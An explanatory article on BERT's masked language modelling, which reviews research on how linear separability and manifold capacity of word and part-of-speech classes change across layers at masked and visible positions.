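# Masked language modelling and the separability of BERT's layers

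## Masked language modelling, layers and linear separability

Masked language modelling (MLM) trains a neural network on plain text by hiding random words in a passage and having the network predict them from the words on both sides. The hidden words serve as the correct answers, so nobody has to label the text. The best-known model trained this way is BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers), which Google released in October 2018. BERT computes a list of numbers for each word, which people use to sort, search and label text, but it is not built to write text.

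Researchers who examined those numbers reported that grammatical categories such as noun and verb seemed to become easier to tell apart, with a very simple rule, the further a text had passed through the network. BERT was not trained to separate these categories. The finding holds only at some places in a text.

### Tokens, layers and attention

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. BERT has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, and a rare word splits into several. Each token enters the network as a vector, a list of numbers that encodes which token it is and where it stands in the text. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which takes in one vector per token and puts out one vector of the same length per token. A token's hidden state at a given layer is the vector that the layer puts out for it. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes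 two sizes of the model. The base version has 12 layers, 768 numbers per hidden state and 110 million weights (the numbers adjusted in training), and the large version has 24 layers, 1,024 numbers per hidden state and 340 million weights. Each token in the base version therefore has thirteen vectors, the input and twelve hidden states.

Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. For token $i$, it scores every token $j$ that it may draw on, turns the scores into weights $\alpha_{ij}$ that sum to one, and takes the weighted sum of their vectors, in the simplest form $a_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} x_j$. The layer adds the result to the token's own vector, and a small network then processes each token separately. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Transformers*, give the example "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired". Attention can mix the vector for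 "chicken" into the vector for "it". If the last word were "wide", the vector for "road" would be the useful one to mix in. A model that attends only to the left computes its vector for "it" without the last word, which shows what "it" refers to.

### Two training objectives

Models of both kinds end with a step that turns a final hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Training raises the probability of the correct token. The quantity it minimises, the loss, is the negative logarithm of that probability, which is zero when the model is certain and right, and grows without limit as the probability falls. Next-token prediction, the method behind GPT and most current chatbots, differs from MLM in which tokens the model has to predict and in what it may use to do so. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked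 Language Modeling?*, write the two losses in matching notation. For a text $x = (x_1, \dots, x_T)$ they are, in essence,

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{next}}(x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})
\qquad
\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLM}}(x) = -\sum_{i \in M} \log p(x_i \mid x_M)
$$

Here $M$ is a set of positions that the training program picks at random, and $x_M$ is the text with those positions hidden. Some versions divide the second sum by the number of positions in $M$. For example, if each word in "The old clock stopped at noon" is one token and the program picks positions 3 and 5, then "clock" and "at" are hidden.

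| Position | Correct token | Context for next-token prediction | Context for MLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | start of text | no prediction |
| 2 | old | The | no prediction |
| 3 | clock | The old | The old [MASK] stopped [MASK] noon |
| 4 | stopped | The old clock | no prediction |
| 5 | at | The old clock stopped | The old [MASK] stopped [MASK] noon |
| 6 | noon | The old clock stopped at | no prediction |

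The next-token loss has six terms and the MLM loss has two. The predictions also differ in difficulty. Almost any noun could follow "The old", so a model might give "clock" a probability of 0.01, for a loss of $-\ln 0.01 \approx 4.6$. A masked model that also sees "stopped" and "noon" might give it 0.4, for a loss of about 0.9. These probabilities are invented for illustration. The masked model does not always have the advantage, since at position 5 it sees "noon" but not "clock".

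MLM has to hide tokens because its attention runs in both directions. If a bidirectional model had to predict the next token of an intact text, that token would already be in its input. A next-token model avoids this by restricting attention, at every layer, to the current token and those before it. In MLM, only the tokens selected for prediction contribute to the loss, and Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Masked Language Models*, call BERT and its descendants inefficient for this reason.

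### How Google trained BERT

BERT's training program selects 15 per cent of the tokens in each passage at random. Of the selected tokens, 80 per cent become the symbol [MASK], 10 per cent become a random token, and 10 per cent stay unchanged. For "my dog is hairy", with the last word selected, the input is usually "my dog is [MASK]", sometimes "my dog is apple" and sometimes the original sentence. The model has to predict "hairy" in all three cases. Across the whole text, 12 per cent of tokens become [MASK], 1.5 per cent become a random token, and 1.5 per cent stay unchanged but still count towards the loss. The other 85 per cent serve only as context.

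The mixture is used because [MASK] never appears in the texts people later run through the model. Training the network to predict only at [MASK] symbols would do little to make its representations of ordinary words useful. With the mixture, the input doesn't show which ordinary-looking tokens the network will be scored on, and Devlin and colleagues argue that this forces it to keep a context-dependent representation of every token.

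Google trained BERT on a second task at the same time, called next-sentence prediction. The model receives two stretches of text and predicts whether the second followed the first in the original. In half the cases it did, and in the other half it comes from a random place in the corpus. The model makes this prediction from the hidden state of a special token at the start of the input, and after training it was right 97 to 98 per cent of the time. When Devlin and colleagues left the task out, accuracy on a question-answering benchmark fell from 88.4 to 84.9 per cent, while accuracy on film-review sentiment hardly changed (92.7 against 92.6). RoBERTa, a later model of the same design, dropped next-sentence prediction. Because both objectives shaped BERT's hidden states, the findings of an experiment on BERT alone cannot all be attributed to masking.

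### Linear separability

Two classes of points are linearly separable if a flat boundary can divide them without error. The boundary is a straight line in two dimensions and the equivalent flat surface in BERT's 768. The classes are separable if there are weights $w$ and a number $b$ such that $w \cdot x + b$ is positive for every point $x$ in one class and negative for every point in the other.

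If the corner $(1,1)$ of a square is red and the other three corners, $(0,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$, are blue, the line $x_1 + x_2 = 1.5$ separates the two classes. If instead $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ are red and the other two corners are blue, no line separates them. Suppose a line $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + b = 0$ did, with the red points on its positive side. The red points would need $w_2 + b > 0$ and $w_1 + b > 0$, which add up to $w_1 + w_2 + 2b > 0$. The blue points would need $b < 0$ and $w_1 + w_2 + b < 0$, which add up to $w_1 + w_2 + 2b < 0$, contradicting the first sum.

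The second colouring becomes separable if we add a third coordinate equal to the product $x_1 x_2$, as Grosse and Ba do in *Multilayer Perceptrons*. This lifts the corner $(1,1)$ off the plane and leaves the other three where they were. The expression $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$ is linear in the three coordinates, and it equals 1 at both red points and 0 at both blue ones. The layers of a neural network can also recompute the coordinates, so classes that no flat boundary could divide at one layer may be separable at the next.

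The new coordinate adds no information, because it is the product of $x_1$ and $x_2$. Likewise, a network as a whole can only transform information already in its input, layer by layer. In a language model, however, attention brings in information from other tokens, so a single token's hidden state can contain information that its own input vector did not.

A flat boundary can rarely separate real clouds of hidden states without error, so researchers measure the degree of separability. One measure is the accuracy of the best linear rule. Another is manifold capacity, roughly the number of class clouds per dimension that a flat boundary can still separate. Both measures can mislead in high dimensions. In 768 dimensions, a flat boundary can produce any labelling of 769 points in general position, including a random one. Perfect separation of a small sample is therefore uninformative, and a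 linear rule has to be tested on examples that were not used to fit it.

### Linear probes

Linear separability is usually measured with a linear probe. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) froze a trained network's weights and fitted a separate linear classifier to the output of each layer. They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points in a system. For a hidden state $h_k$ at layer $k$, the probe computes $\operatorname{softmax}(W h_k + b)$, where softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities. Only $W$ and $b$ are trained. A probe for 33 parts of speech on BERT's base model has 25,377 trainable parameters ($33 \times 768$ weights and 33 offsets), while the model has 110 million. Fitting the probe is a convex problem, so every local minimum is also a global minimum, and a poor score is unlikely to result from a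 bad fit.

Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, an image classifier, and found that the probes' error fell from 99 per cent at the input to 31 per cent at the last layer they probed, with almost no reversals. This surprised them because the training loss applies directly only to the last layer, so separability in earlier layers is a by-product. In *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025), the same test was run on a 152-layer image network and a vision transformer, and accuracy again rose almost linearly with depth.

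These results are limited evidence about BERT for two reasons. First, the image probes predicted the same categories that the networks were trained on, whereas a part-of-speech probe predicts labels that appear nowhere in BERT's training, so those labels may not follow the same path through the layers. Second, the same 2016 paper found that in a small, untrained network for handwritten digits, the probes' error already fell from 8 per cent to 2 per cent through the random layers. A rise in probe accuracy with depth is therefore weak evidence about training unless it is compared with an untrained copy of the network. Even a high score after training shows only that a linear rule can extract the label, not that the network uses it, a caution about probes that Bau Lab's tutorial *Auxiliary Models for Interpretability* also gives.

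### Frozen features and fine-tuning

Probing is a form of frozen evaluation, in which the pretrained weights stay fixed and only the new classifier is trained. Fine-tuning also adjusts the pretrained weights, using the new task's labelled examples. Both are forms of transfer, the use of what a model learned in pretraining for another purpose. Frozen evaluation measures the features as they are, while fine-tuning measures how good a starting point the weights are, so a network with awkwardly arranged features may still score well after fine-tuning.

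Devlin and colleagues compared fine-tuning the base model with using its frozen features to find names of people, places and organisations in news text. Fine-tuning scored 96.4 on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed names and false alarms. The best frozen version, which joined the hidden states of the top four layers, scored 96.1, and the input vectors alone scored 91.0. The classifier on the frozen features was a two-layer recurrent network rather than a linear probe, so these scores do not show how much of the information a linear probe could have recovered.

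The same team's test of the masking recipe shows the difference between fine-tuning and frozen features more clearly. They compared the 80/10/10 version of BERT on the names task with one trained by always replacing selected tokens with [MASK]. Always using [MASK] lowered the score from 95.4 to 94.9 after fine-tuning and from 94.9 to 94.0 with frozen features. Fine-tuning seems to have made up for some of the loss. Fine-tuning is also noisier, which is why Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tried six learning rates for every combination of model and dataset and repeated the procedure with five random seeds.

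### The claim, and the two kinds of position

The claim about BERT has three parts, and each could be true without the others:

1. Classes of words, such as parts of speech, become more linearly separable as a text passes through the layers.
2. The masked objective causes this.
3. The resulting features transfer to other tasks.

Measuring layers provides evidence for the first. The second requires comparing networks that differ only in their training objective, because the architecture alone, or any sensible language objective, might produce the same rise. The third requires scores on other tasks, and the answer may differ between frozen and fine-tuned models.

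All three depend on which hidden states one looks at. *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* (2020), the main source of the claim, reports that separability rises with depth at masked positions, where [MASK] replaces the token, and falls with depth at visible positions, where the token itself is in the input.

Masked and visible words start from different kinds of input vector, which explains much of this. Every [MASK] enters the network as the same symbol, so only its position distinguishes the input vector of a hidden noun from that of a hidden verb. Any later separation must come from context, added layer by layer, so separability can do almost nothing but rise. The input vector of a visible word such as "clock" already identifies the word. Because most English words belong mainly to one part of speech, a linear rule can do well on these input vectors, and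 mixing in context can easily blur the distinction.

This weakens the inference from separability to transfer. Someone who uses BERT to find names or judge sentiment gives it complete sentences with no [MASK] tokens and builds a classifier on the hidden states of visible tokens. The clearest rise in separability across layers is therefore observed at [MASK] positions, which the later task never contains.

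## Separability rises with depth at masked positions in BERT

The measurements behind the claim about BERT use manifold capacity, which comes from research on vision. The hidden states that one layer produces for many different nouns form a cloud of points in 768 dimensions, called the class manifold for nouns. Verbs, adjectives and the other word classes form their own clouds, so there are $P$ clouds in $N$ dimensions. Suppose each cloud is randomly labelled plus or minus, and we look for a flat boundary with every plus cloud on one side and every minus cloud on the other. Such a boundary exists for nearly every labelling when $P/N$ is small and for hardly any when it is large. *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* (Cohen, Chung and colleagues, 2020) defines the capacity as the value of $P/N$ at which this change occurs, which it does quite abruptly.

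A linear probe is used to test for particular divisions of the classes, such as nouns against everything else. Capacity concerns arbitrary divisions made by coin toss, which might group nouns, prepositions and numerals against verbs, adverbs and pronouns, so a layer can do well on one test and badly on the other.

### Two reference values

The highest possible capacity is 2, and it belongs to classes that have shrunk to single points. Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017), in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, start from a counting result that Thomas Cover proved in the 1960s. There are $2^P$ ways to label $P$ points in $N$ dimensions. If the points are in general position, a flat boundary through the origin can produce

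$$
C(P,N) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\binom{P-1}{k}
$$

of them. The four corners of a square make a small example. A line with an offset in two dimensions counts as a boundary through the origin in three, so $N=3$ and $P=4$, and the formula gives $2(1+3+3)=14$ of the 16 labellings. The two missing ones give diagonally opposite corners the same colour, which is the case that no line can separate.

The ratio $C(P,N)/2^P$ equals the probability of fewer than $N$ heads in $P-1$ tosses of a fair coin. About half the tosses come up heads, so as $P$ grows the probability falls past one half at $P=2N$, and it falls steeply when $N$ is large. In 768 dimensions, nearly every labelling of 1,400 points is linearly separable, but almost no labelling of 1,700 points is.

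Classes with no structure set the lower bound on capacity. If one assigns $M \cdot P$ points to $P$ classes at random, with $M$ points per class, the classes have no shape that a boundary could exploit. Every point then counts separately, and the capacity is $2/M$. The BERT study used 50 points per class, which gives $2/50 = 0.04$. Because this bound depends on the number of points sampled, capacities from studies with different sample sizes are not directly comparable. To correct for this, Cohen's team divided each capacity by $2/M$.

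### Radius, dimension and correlation

Between 0.04 and 2, the capacity depends on how far the clouds extend, in how many directions, and how their centres lie relative to one another. The first two are defined using anchor points. When the boundary has the widest possible gap on both sides, at most one point from each cloud helps fix the boundary's position, and Chung and colleagues call this the cloud's anchor point. It moves when the other clouds or the labels change. In an illustration by Cohen and colleagues, a cloud of vase images has one anchor point when the boundary divides vases from head cabbages and another when it divides them from birdhouses. Over many arrangements, the anchor points trace out the part of the cloud that matters for separation. The class radius is their spread relative to the average distance between class centres, and the class dimension is the effective number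 of directions in which they spread.

Higher dimension lowers capacity because a boundary must avoid cutting the cloud in any direction. If a cloud extended without limit along $D$ directions, the boundary would have to run parallel to all of them, and the capacity would be $1/(D+\tfrac12)$, which is less than 0.1 for ten directions.

Real clouds are finite, and for them it helps to think in terms of the margin $\kappa$, the gap that the boundary must leave on each side. Elizabeth Gardner's theory of single points, on which Chung's team built, gives their capacity at a required margin:

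$$
\alpha_0(\kappa)^{-1} = \int_{-\infty}^{\kappa} \frac{e^{-t^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,(t-\kappa)^2\,dt
$$

This yields 2 with no margin, 0.52 with a margin of 1 and 0.20 with a margin of 2, where 1 is the typical distance of a randomly placed point from the boundary. A cloud with radius $R$ and dimension $D$ behaves much like a single point that needs a margin of $R\sqrt{D}$, since the boundary must clear the centre by about that much to miss the rest of the cloud. For clouds of many dimensions the capacity is then approximately

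$$
\alpha \approx (1+R^2)\,\alpha_0(R\sqrt{D}) \approx \frac{1+R^2}{1+R^2D}
$$

where the second step is good once $R\sqrt{D}$ exceeds about 2. The radii and dimensions in the next table are invented. The last column gives the number of dimensions in which 33 such classes would be at capacity.

| Clouds | Radius | Dimension | Capacity | Dimensions for 33 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 unstructured points per class | | | 0.04 | 825 |
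| Wide clouds | 1.0 | 36 | 0.054 | 611 |
| Dimension halved | 1.0 | 18 | 0.105 | 314 |
| Radius halved | 0.5 | 36 | 0.125 | 264 |
| Both halved | 0.5 | 18 | 0.227 | 145 |
| Single points | 0 | 0 | 2 | 17 |

The approximation does fairly well on a real network, the image classifier AlexNet. Cohen and colleagues measured a class dimension of more than 80 in the early layers and about 20 in the last, while the radius fell from above 1.4 to 0.8. With these figures, the approximation gives capacities of about 0.019 and 0.12, a sixfold rise. Each class had roughly 100 images, so the capacity would be 0.02 if the images had no class structure. This is close to the early-layer estimate, and Cohen and colleagues also found that the classes of raw images looked like random points.

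Correlation between the class centres lowers the capacity. If all the centres have length 1 and any two have a cosine of 0.75, they share a common component, and the part that distinguishes each centre has a length of only $\sqrt{1-0.75}=0.5$. Any labelling that puts about half the classes on each side has to rely on that part. A cloud with a radius of 0.5 then has an effective radius of 1, because its radius equals the length of the distinguishing part, and this takes the capacity in the table from 0.125 back to 0.054. The 2017 theory assumed uncorrelated clouds. Cohen's team extended it to correlated ones, which made it applicable to trained networks.

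### How to measure capacity

A bisection search can find the capacity by brute force. Each trial projects all the points at random from 768 dimensions down to a smaller number $n$, labels the classes at random, and checks whether a separating boundary exists. If more than half of many trials succeed, $n$ is larger than it needs to be and the search continues in the lower half of the range; otherwise it continues in the upper half. Ten halvings narrow 768 possibilities to one. The capacity is the number of classes $P$ divided by the $n$ at which half the trials succeed. For example, 33 classes that reach that point at 264 dimensions have a capacity of 0.125.

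The search starts from BERT's 768 dimensions, so it cannot measure a capacity below $33/768 = 0.043$ with 33 classes, or below 0.104 with 80. Poorly separated classes fall below these limits. An alternative is the mean-field method that *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* adopts from computational neuroscience. It replaces the combined effect of all the other clouds with a random average, and computes capacity, radius and dimension from the shape of each cloud. It is exact only when there are very many classes and dimensions, and 33 classes is too few. The change from layer to layer is therefore more trustworthy than any single value.

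### What the team measured

The 2020 study covers five pretrained models, among them BERT, RoBERTa and OpenAI GPT, and sorts words into classes in five ways:

- 80 individual words, where a class is one word as it occurs in different sentences
- 33 part-of-speech tags
- 61 semantic tags, which label words by the kind of meaning they contribute
- named entities, by type
- 22 depths in the sentence's syntax tree, meaning the number of steps from the word at the root to the word in question

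Each class contains 50 instances, and the team repeated the sampling five times. At masked positions, the class label is the masked word, so each point in the cloud for "clock" is the hidden state of a [MASK] that replaced "clock" in a sentence.

### Capacity at the hidden words

At masked positions, capacity rises with depth for both individual words and categories. It starts low because [MASK] vectors differ only by position at the input, where a capacity much above 0.04 is hardly possible. The part-of-speech classes contain 1,650 points (33 classes of 50). If these points had no structure, well under 1 per cent of labellings would be linearly separable, even with all 768 dimensions.

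The training objective nearly requires the rise for individual words. BERT's output step scores each vocabulary token with a linear function of the final hidden state, and it predicts "clock" correctly when that token has the highest score. If a model often predicts masked words correctly, its last-layer states for different words must therefore be largely linearly separable.

The finding is more informative for parts of speech, because BERT's training never labels words as nouns or verbs. But it need not mean that BERT has learned grammar separately from predicting words. When BERT narrows a masked word down to "clock", "watch" or "engine", it has also narrowed it down to a noun, so grouping by part of speech could be a by-product of predicting words. How far theory supports this idea is a separate question. Some overlap between parts of speech must also remain, because the sentence doesn't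 always determine which one is missing. For example, the masked word in "She was [MASK]" could be an adjective, a participle or a noun.

With depth, the clouds get smaller, occupy fewer directions, and have less correlated centres, all of which increase separability. Separability could have risen without all three changes, because a large drop in radius can outweigh a rise in dimension. In Cohen's image networks, class dimension rose in some intermediate layers before it fell.

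Smaller, lower-dimensional clouds also leave wider margins. With 33 classes in all 768 dimensions, which is more than the capacity requires, the formula above gives a maximum margin of about 0.75 for the wide clouds in the table and about 3.2 for clouds with half the radius and half the dimension. A wider margin lets a new example land farther from the old ones and still be on the correct side of the boundary. So where clouds contract as they do at [MASK], the theory predicts more numerous and more robust boundaries.

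Classes for different tree depths do not become separable in the way that words and part-of-speech tags do. One possible explanation is that depth helps little in guessing a missing word, so the training objective does little to separate words by depth. Another is that capacity may be a poor measure for an ordered quantity like depth. A network might encode depth as position along a line, with depth 1 at one end and depth 22 at the other. A linear rule could then read depth off the line, but a flat boundary cuts a line only once, so it could not separate the odd depths from the even ones. Random labellings contain many such alternations, so tree depth could have low capacity and still be easy to read linearly. This objection has less force for parts of speech, which have no natural order.

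### Untrained networks and a next-token model

A rise in capacity with depth, like a rise in probe accuracy, needs to be compared with results from an untrained copy of the network. Attention carries information from neighbouring words into the [MASK] position even when its weights are random, and neighbouring words are good clues to grammar (a word after "the" is rarely a verb). Cohen and colleagues found that capacity and geometry improved very little from layer to layer in an untrained AlexNet, so in that case training accounts for nearly all of the rise. When they shuffled the images among the classes in the trained network, capacity stayed flat across all layers, which shows that the rise depends on the real categories and would not occur for arbitrary groupings of the images.

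The image result does not carry over directly to language. An untrained image network starts from pixels, in which object classes have almost no linear structure, whereas an untrained BERT starts from context words that each have a distinct vector. Even a random mixture of these vectors is enough to distinguish the word after "the" from the word after "they". Separability should therefore rise somewhat at masked positions without any training, and only the rise above that baseline is evidence about what BERT learned.

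Masking cannot mean the same thing for OpenAI GPT as for BERT, because GPT was trained without a [MASK] symbol. This complicates the comparison between them, which looks like a test of whether the masked objective is responsible for the rise in separability. One can put some other token in the gap, but GPT was not trained to fill gaps, so this may understate what it can do. Alternatively, one can take the hidden state of the word just before the gap, from which GPT does predict the missing word. This is a fair test of GPT's normal task, but the label then belongs to a word at a different position from the hidden state.

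With either choice, GPT receives only the words to the left. If GPT's clouds are less separable, the missing right-hand context is enough to explain it, regardless of how the objective affected the features. The training texts also differ, since GPT was trained on books and BERT on books and Wikipedia. The comparison can show whether separability also grows with depth in a network that was never trained to fill gaps, but it cannot isolate the effect of masking.

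### The same measure on large language models

Researchers have since applied manifold capacity to much larger models, all trained on next-token prediction. In *The Geometry of Prompting*, Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025) used it to study how prompts change the hidden states of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights and 4,096 numbers per hidden state. They had another language model write 1,000 sentences, each with one of five sentiments, one of five topics and one of five intents. Llama had to name the category for half of these sentences after a plain instruction, 1 to 40 worked examples, or a "soft prompt", a short run of input vectors trained for the purpose. The researchers measured capacity both on the hidden states averaged over the sentence's own tokens and on those at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

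Worked examples in the prompt made the categories more separable in the sentence's own tokens in the early and middle layers, while the instruction had little effect there. At the last token, the instruction raised capacity from about layer 8 onwards, and examples raised it further. With five examples or fewer, however, the instruction gave more accurate answers than the examples did, even though the categories were less separable with it. Accuracy ranged from below 0.1 to about 0.6 across different sets of five examples, but capacity at the last token hardly changed, and even the least accurate runs had a higher capacity than the instruction did.

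Kirsanov and colleagues conclude that the failures lie in the readout, because the hidden states separate the categories but the model's fixed output step does not line up with the boundary between them. Their result with swapped labels fits this. When the examples consistently used the wrong category names, such as "Anger" for joyful sentences, the categories were as separable as with the correct names, yet accuracy was low. Capacity measures what the best possible linear rule could do, whereas accuracy depends on the model's own output step. The team repeated its main single-task experiments on two public datasets and on the smaller Gemma 2, so the pattern does not rest on artificial sentences alone.

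The last token of a prompt is the closest equivalent to a [MASK] in a next-token model, because the network must predict something there that it cannot see. Categories also become separable at that position in Llama, which suggests that the rise in BERT comes more from the need to make a prediction than from masking itself. The comparison is loose, however. Kirsanov's team used labellings of one category against the other four, while BERT's capacity concerns random groupings. Uneven labellings are easier to separate, so the numbers are not comparable.

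Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tracked capacity along the text that a model writes as it reasons. Their main model, Ministral 3 8B Reasoning, had to evaluate nested true-or-false expressions with 31 operations, one at a time. It got 254 of 256 final answers right when it wrote out the steps and 59 per cent when it had to answer immediately. For each operation, the researchers sorted the 256 hidden states at a given point in the text by whether its correct result was true or false.

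With just two classes and one labelling of interest, capacity takes a simpler form. Flip the sign of every point in the "false" class. A boundary through the origin separates the classes exactly when all the points now lie on one side of it. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the cone that the flipped points span, meaning all their sums with non-negative weights, and let $\mathbf{t}$ be a random vector whose entries are independent standard normal numbers. Then

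$$
\alpha = \frac{2}{N^*}, \qquad N^* = \big\langle \lVert \Pi_{\mathcal{V}}(\mathbf{t}) \rVert^2 \big\rangle
$$

where $\Pi_{\mathcal{V}}$ projects onto the cone and the brackets denote an average over $\mathbf{t}$. $N^*$ is the number of random dimensions that suffice for separation. Two single points at right angles give $N^*=1$ and a capacity of 2, the same ceiling as before. If all 256 points are at right angles to one another, each adds a half to $N^*$, and the capacity is $2/128$, or about 0.016, which again agrees with the unstructured value for 128 points per class. The calculation needs no search and no trained classifier.

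Capacity for an operation rose sharply just before the model wrote its result, fell, and rose again, less strongly, when a later operation needed that result. The second rise persisted when the prompt made the model omit the earlier results from its written working, so it does not merely reflect the model preparing to copy a word. Chun and colleagues found the same pattern in two other models and in a task about whether applicants met a list of criteria. Their models are small to medium in size, and both tasks have a fixed tree of steps.

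Linear probes on the same hidden states still recovered an operation's result with more than 90 per cent accuracy while the model worked on the next two operations, although capacity had by then fallen close to the random baseline. Chun and colleagues propose that the model clears its workspace by moving old results out of the directions it computes with. A simpler explanation is that the hidden states vary with whatever the model is computing next, which widens both clouds in directions unrelated to the old result. This lowers capacity, but the direction that encodes the old result may be intact, and a trained probe can find that direction and ignore the rest. A layer of BERT could likewise lose capacity for a category while a probe still recovers it almost perfectly.

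## Separability falls with depth at most visible words in BERT

At visible positions, where the word itself is in the input, separability falls with depth instead of rising. In *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations*, the capacity of individual words is highest in the embedding layer (the input vectors before any attention) and drops steeply afterwards. The 80 word classes are the most frequent words in a corpus of news articles, such as "the", "of" and "company". The network contributes little to their high initial capacity, because at the input the 50 instances of a word such as "of" share one word vector and differ only in position, so each class is nearly a single point.

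Capacity falls less for linguistic categories than for words. It dropped by 0.6 for words and 0.06 for semantic tags, and hardly changed for named entities or depth in the syntax tree. For parts of speech, a table from the team's fine-tuning experiment, with results after a single training step, implies a fall from about 0.15 in the embedding layer to 0.09, apparently at the last layer. Points without class structure would have a capacity of 0.04.

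Even so, capacity stayed higher overall at visible positions than at masked ones. RoBERTa, ALBERT, DistilBERT and OpenAI GPT showed the same pattern. GPT learned by predicting the next token, so the fall with depth does not depend on masking.

### How context spreads a word out

Class radius, class dimension and the correlation between class centres all grow with depth at visible positions, and each increase lowers capacity. Attention explains the growth in radius and dimension. The "of" in "a cup of tea" and the "of" in "the fall of Rome" enter the network as almost the same vector. After one layer, the first vector also contains information about "cup" and "tea", and the second about "fall" and "Rome". Further layers mix in more context, so the vectors for 50 instances of "of" in 50 different sentences move apart.

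Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured this drift as the average cosine similarity between a word's hidden states in different sentences, corrected for the roughly similar directions of all hidden states. This similarity falls towards the upper layers of BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, an older recurrent network. *Using Paraphrases to Study Properties of Contextual Embeddings* (2022) compared BERT's hidden states for words across pairs of paraphrased sentences. Two occurrences of the same word grew less alike with depth, which enlarges each word's cloud of hidden states, while different words grew more alike, which brings the clouds closer together.

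Training causes the fall. In a copy of BERT with random weights, capacity at visible positions neither rose nor fell across the layers. At masked positions, the untrained copy's capacity fell with depth, so the rise in the trained network is also learned.

BERT's training may explain why visible words become less separable with depth. Most of them serve only as context, so the loss never requires the last layer to identify them. The paper describes a competition between gaining information from neighbouring words and keeping information about the word itself.

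Later work that included newer models also found that words become less separable with depth, but it reported better results for grammatical categories. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) fitted linear probes to every layer of 25 models, from BERT to models with 8 billion weights. In English, accuracy at identifying a word's base form ("walk" for "walked") started between 0.8 and 1.0 and declined with depth, most sharply in BERT and a related masked model, DeBERTa. Accuracy at identifying the inflection, such as plural or past tense, stayed between 0.9 and 1.0 at every layer. Li and Subramani note that part of the gap may come from task difficulty, because there are far more base forms than inflections.

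### Words with several tags

The 2020 study measured part-of-speech capacity on 25 words that each occur with at least three different tags, including "back", "close", "down" and "half". For these words, capacity rose with depth, while radius, dimension and centre correlation fell. For a random sample of words, capacity fell with depth and the other three measures rose.

The set is less varied than "three parts of speech" suggests, because the tags also distinguish verb forms. "Come" qualifies as a base form, a present tense and a past participle, all of them verb forms. The list covers 13 tags, compared with 33 in the main experiment.

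In two-dimensional plots of these words, the words are well separated in the first layer, and the different tags of each word lie almost on top of one another. In higher layers, each word's cloud of points gets larger and splits into sub-clusters by tag. *LayerFlow* (2025) shows a similar split for the word "active" in BERT's middle layers, where uses before a noun ("an active volcano") group apart from uses after a verb ("the volcano is still active").

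Much like [MASK], these visible words start with a vector that doesn't determine their tag. "Close" enters the network as the same vector whether it is a verb or an adjective, so only context can distinguish the two, whereas the input vector for "the" already identifies its tag.

The gain was largest in the middle layers and then shrank. The team tentatively suggests that the last layers prepare to predict word identity, which brings the different uses of a word closer together again.

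### Classes with few words and classes with many

The same reasoning applies to whole parts of speech. Linguists call a word class closed if its membership is fixed and usually small, and open if it readily gains new words. The team put 17 tags in each group. The closed group includes determiners, prepositions and pronouns, and the open group covers nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. The sorting is imperfect because the tag for foreign words is in both groups and the closed group includes numerals, which are unlimited in number.

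The tag for "to" covers only that word, so its class is the same as the class for the word itself and becomes tangled with depth in the same way. Closed classes are well separated in the embedding layer, but their radius and dimension grow with depth and their separability drops. Open classes start out tangled, because nothing makes the input vectors of thousands of nouns lie close together, and they change little. For both part-of-speech and semantic tags, the more distinct words a class contained, the more of its capacity it kept from the first layer to the last.

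The way capacity combines classes explains how the closed ones can drag down the total without sinking it. If class $\mu$ contributes $\alpha_\mu$, the overall capacity is the harmonic mean

$$
\alpha = \Big( \frac{1}{P} \sum_{\mu=1}^{P} \frac{1}{\alpha_\mu} \Big)^{-1}
$$

which the lowest values dominate. Suppose that half the classes are closed and contribute 0.5 each, and the other half are open and contribute 0.1 each (both numbers are invented). The capacity is then 0.167. If the closed classes fall to 0.1 while the open ones stay put, it becomes 0.1. A fivefold loss in the closed classes costs 40 per cent overall, which is about the size of the real fall in part-of-speech capacity.

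Ethayarajh's measurements show why separability falls most for function words. Words like "the", "of" and "to" have few distinct meanings, but their hidden states are among the most variable because they occur in the widest range of sentences. *The Changing Geometry of Grammar* (2026) found in four models that function words and content words follow such different paths through the network that a classifier can tell them apart from geometric measurements at each layer, without access to the word itself.

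### Falling capacity, rising probe accuracy

The fall in part-of-speech capacity seems to contradict earlier results from linear probes, whose accuracy on visible words generally rises with depth. *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations* (Liu, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) reported 96.95 per cent accuracy for part-of-speech tagging from BERT's best layer, against 90.49 per cent from word vectors that ignore context.

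The 2020 team trained a linear classifier to separate each tag from all the others and measured the share of the tag's own test instances that it classified correctly. This share rose with depth when they trained on 80 per cent of the data and tested on 20, as Liu and colleagues had, but fell when they trained on 10 per cent and tested on 90. Under both splits, the typical instance moved closer to the boundary with depth. At masked positions, accuracy rose with depth under both splits. If the classifiers used the same samples as the capacity measurements, the smaller training set had five instances per tag and the larger one had 40.

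The team reconciles these results by proposing that hidden states become more tangled overall, which lowers capacity, while the uses of each word separate by tag, which helps a probe. A small invented example shows that both can happen at once, and that the size of the training set determines which effect a probe detects.

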